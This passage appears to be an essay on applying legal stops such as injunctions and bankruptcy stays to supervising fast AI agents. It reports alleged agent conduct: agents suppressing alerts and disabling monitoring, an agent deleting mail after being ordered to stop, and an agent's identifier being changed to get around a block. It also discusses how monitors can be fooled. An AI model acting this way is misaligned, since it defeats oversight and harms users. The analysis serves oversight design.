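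So most of those stops protected a company that turned out to be in the wrong. The figure leaves out cases that settled, and a company has good reason to sue over even a weak patent if suing delays its competitor. We shouldn't expect the same rate from judges who have looked at the evidence. But the figure does suggest how unreliable a stop can be when the person who benefits from it can start it without persuading anybody.

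Interim orders may also favour richer companies. In *Tilting the Table?* (2001), Jean Lanjouw and Josh Lerner studied 252 American patent suits and found that financially stronger plaintiffs were more likely to request preliminary injunctions. This fits their theory that a rich company can use an injunction to raise a poorer rival's costs until the rival has to settle. But a large company may also request an injunction because it has more sales to lose, so the finding doesn't prove bad faith.

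Perplexity called Amazon's demands bullying. Amazon had launched AI agents of its own in 2025, so it had a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep a competitor's agent out. Perplexity had the resources to appeal within a day, but a two-person developer might have withdrawn the product. If platforms gain the power to pause other companies' agents, some will probably use it against competitors.

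### What California is asking for

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could lead to a much broader order, but it doesn't appear to seek an interim one. The title of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mentions an injunction but doesn't specify the stage. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says the state wants orders to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate a public nuisance, as well as penalties of $2,500 per violation, restitution and the surrender of profits. Neither that list nor Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) mentions a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction. The state could still request one later in a separate motion.

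In California, a public body enforcing a law that specifically provides for injunctions would have an advantage that Amazon lacked. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a decision of California's Supreme Court, the public body first has to show that it will probably win. The judge then presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. The National Labor Relations Board did not get this presumption from the federal courts in *Starbucks*.

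California filed its suit on 16 November, 126 days after the attack ended, so an interim order could only affect future tests. OpenAI says it has since isolated its test environments more thoroughly, tightened internet access and added monitoring. A judge would have to ask, as Breyer did in *Winter*, how much harm remains likely with those safeguards. Boone also quotes OpenAI's reply that California is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If other labs do have the same problem, an order against OpenAI alone would leave much of the risk in place.

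### Speed and numbers

Courts act too slowly for anyone to supervise an agent by going to court over each action. At one tool call every 3 seconds, an agent could make 3.6 million calls in the 125 days that Amazon waited for its injunction. The Ninth Circuit issued its first stay only six days after Perplexity appealed, but an agent could make about 173,000 calls in that time.

The best reply is that a company can borrow the rules without the timetable. It can work out beforehand which deletions it couldn't repair, and software can apply the answer in milliseconds. But it can't hear evidence about a particular deletion beforehand, and hearing evidence is one of the main reasons judges take so long. Losing that evidence matters, though perhaps less than it sounds. In Amazon's case, four months of preparation led to a short order that depended on a legal question, which the appeals court answered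 the other way. A clear rule about who is responsible for an agent's access would probably have helped Chesney more than another month of evidence.

Courts also decide few enough cases that the losing side can appeal. No company could offer a second hearing for 10,000 held actions a day. But this volume makes it possible to measure mistakes, which courts have barely managed to do. If an expert re-examines a random 200 of the day's holds and finds 10 unjustified, the true share of unjustified holds is probably between 3% and 9%. The company can then adjust its rules the next morning.

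Sampling works much less well for rare disasters. If one released action in 100,000 were catastrophic, an expert who re-examined 200 releases a day would find one about every 500 days. A company would have to hold every action that could do that much damage, or limit what the agent can access.

### Nobody to complain and nobody to answer

A court acts only when somebody asks it to. People harmed by an agent often don't know about the harm, or learn about it too late. California's complaint, as Xinhua describes it, alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, outsiders had no public account of at least 53 incidents, and so had little chance to ask a court to act on them.

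An automated monitor can take the place of the complainant, and it has the advantage of watching all the time. But it can raise a thousand alerts for almost nothing, while Amazon had to pay lawyers, produce evidence and risk having to post a bond, all of which discourage weak requests. A company could restore some of that discipline by charging the cost of unnecessary stops to the team that maintains the monitor. It would have to charge the team for missed alarms too, because a team charged only for false alarms will make the monitor less sensitive.

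The opposing party is harder to replace. Amazon's security evidence looked weaker once Perplexity pointed out that the expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks. Most reviews of an agent have no opposing party to raise such objections. The person who assigned the task can sometimes explain an odd action, but may be asleep or know little about the agent's steps.

A second AI model could argue for letting the action proceed while the first argues against it. This might bring out an innocent explanation that a single reviewer would miss, and the models can exchange arguments in seconds. But two models from the same developer may miss the same things, and neither model has a stake in the outcome. The approach would need to be tested on real alerts before anyone could assume that it works as well as two opposing parties.

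Both courts and supervisors also depend on honest evidence. Amazon's accusation that Perplexity misled the Ninth Circuit is unproven, but a company that misleads a court risks penalties and losing the judge's trust. Agents have no such reason to keep the record accurate. According to Boone, California says in its complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Supervisors would therefore need a log that the agent cannot change.

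### Agents cannot be held in contempt

An injunction is a written order that works only because people who disobey it risk fines or prison for contempt of court. Chesney's order therefore applied to Perplexity, its employees and anyone acting with them, and it required the company to declare under its own name that it had complied. The order didn't address the Assistant, which Smith later called a tool, not a person, under the statute.

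Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her mail after she ordered it to stop, and the threat of punishment that backs a court order would not have helped. This difference matters less for a company's own agent, because the company can cut off the agent's access whether or not the agent obeys, while a court has no equally direct way to enforce its orders.

Overseers are in a worse position when the agent belongs to somebody else. In September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that users began seeing a notice saying an unauthorized agent had broken Amazon's terms. Blocking Muse was far quicker than a lawsuit, but blocking requires Amazon to recognize the agent. Amazon had also blocked Perplexity's agent, Comet, at first, and the two companies still dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed Comet's identifier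 to get around the block.

A technical block on an outside agent may thus last only until its developer, or the agent itself, finds another way in. The threat of penalties against the developer then becomes useful again. A block can act within seconds, and a court order can complement it by forbidding the company to evade it. But the order requires an identifiable company within the court's reach, so the order and its penalties would do little about an agent that an anonymous person runs from another country.

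### Stops that begin without a judge

Some legal stops begin automatically, without a judge first weighing the harms. When a person or company files for bankruptcy in the United States, creditors must immediately halt lawsuits, repossessions and most other attempts to collect. For example, a bank due to auction a house at 10:00 must cancel the auction if the owner files at 9:55. If the auctioneer hasn't heard about the filing and sells the house, most courts treat the sale as void.

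This automatic stay prevents a race in which creditors seize what they can and break up a business that would have been worth more whole. Lawmakers could skip case-by-case balancing because the trigger is easy to recognize, the danger is similar in every bankruptcy, and a creditor can usually wait. They made exceptions for matters that shouldn't wait, including criminal prosecutions and many actions by regulators.

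The judge considers individual cases after the stay takes effect. A creditor can ask the judge to lift the stay for good cause, for example because the truck that secures its loan is losing $1,000 of value a month and nobody is compensating the creditor. If the request concerns property, the stay generally ends for that creditor 30 days after the request unless the judge continues it, so the creditor doesn't lose merely because the court is slow. The debtor has the burden of proof on most issues.

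This arrangement seems to fit fast agents better than asking a judge's four questions before every stop. Software can detect a command to delete a storage volume as easily as a clerk can recognize a bankruptcy petition, and it can hold the command without waiting for a complaint. The agent's owner can then ask for a quick release. The system could also adapt the rule that voids a late auction, by reversing actions the agent takes between the order to stop and the moment it takes effect. It could do this by default wherever reversal is possible, without checking whether each action was harmful.

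Automatic stops work much less well for disputed conduct. Had Amazon's lawsuit automatically barred the Assistant until the appeals court ruled, Perplexity would have lost access for 273 days over a claim that the court then thought would probably fail. Software can check whether an agent is deleting a volume, but four judges took nine months to consider whether the Assistant had accessed a computer without authorization, and they disagreed.

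The rule for generic drugs also shows how companies can exploit a delay that they can trigger themselves. Some brand-name companies listed more patents after a generic application arrived, then sued again to start another 30-month delay. The Federal Trade Commission found this pattern for eight drugs, with extra delays of 4 to 40 months. In 2003 Congress largely limited companies to one such delay per application.

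Bankruptcy law has a similar safeguard against people who file repeatedly to delay repossession. If a court dismissed an individual's earlier case within the past year, the stay in the new case generally lasts only 30 days unless the judge extends it. After two dismissals in a year, no stay begins automatically, and the debtor has to ask for one.

A company could treat its monitors the same way. If a detector's last two alarms were false, its next alarm might hold an agent for one minute instead of ten. That would limit the damage from a faulty detector, but an attacker who knew the rule could set off two false alarms and do the real harm on the third attempt. The hold for deletions and large payments should therefore stay at full length regardless of earlier false alarms, and the company should repair the detector.
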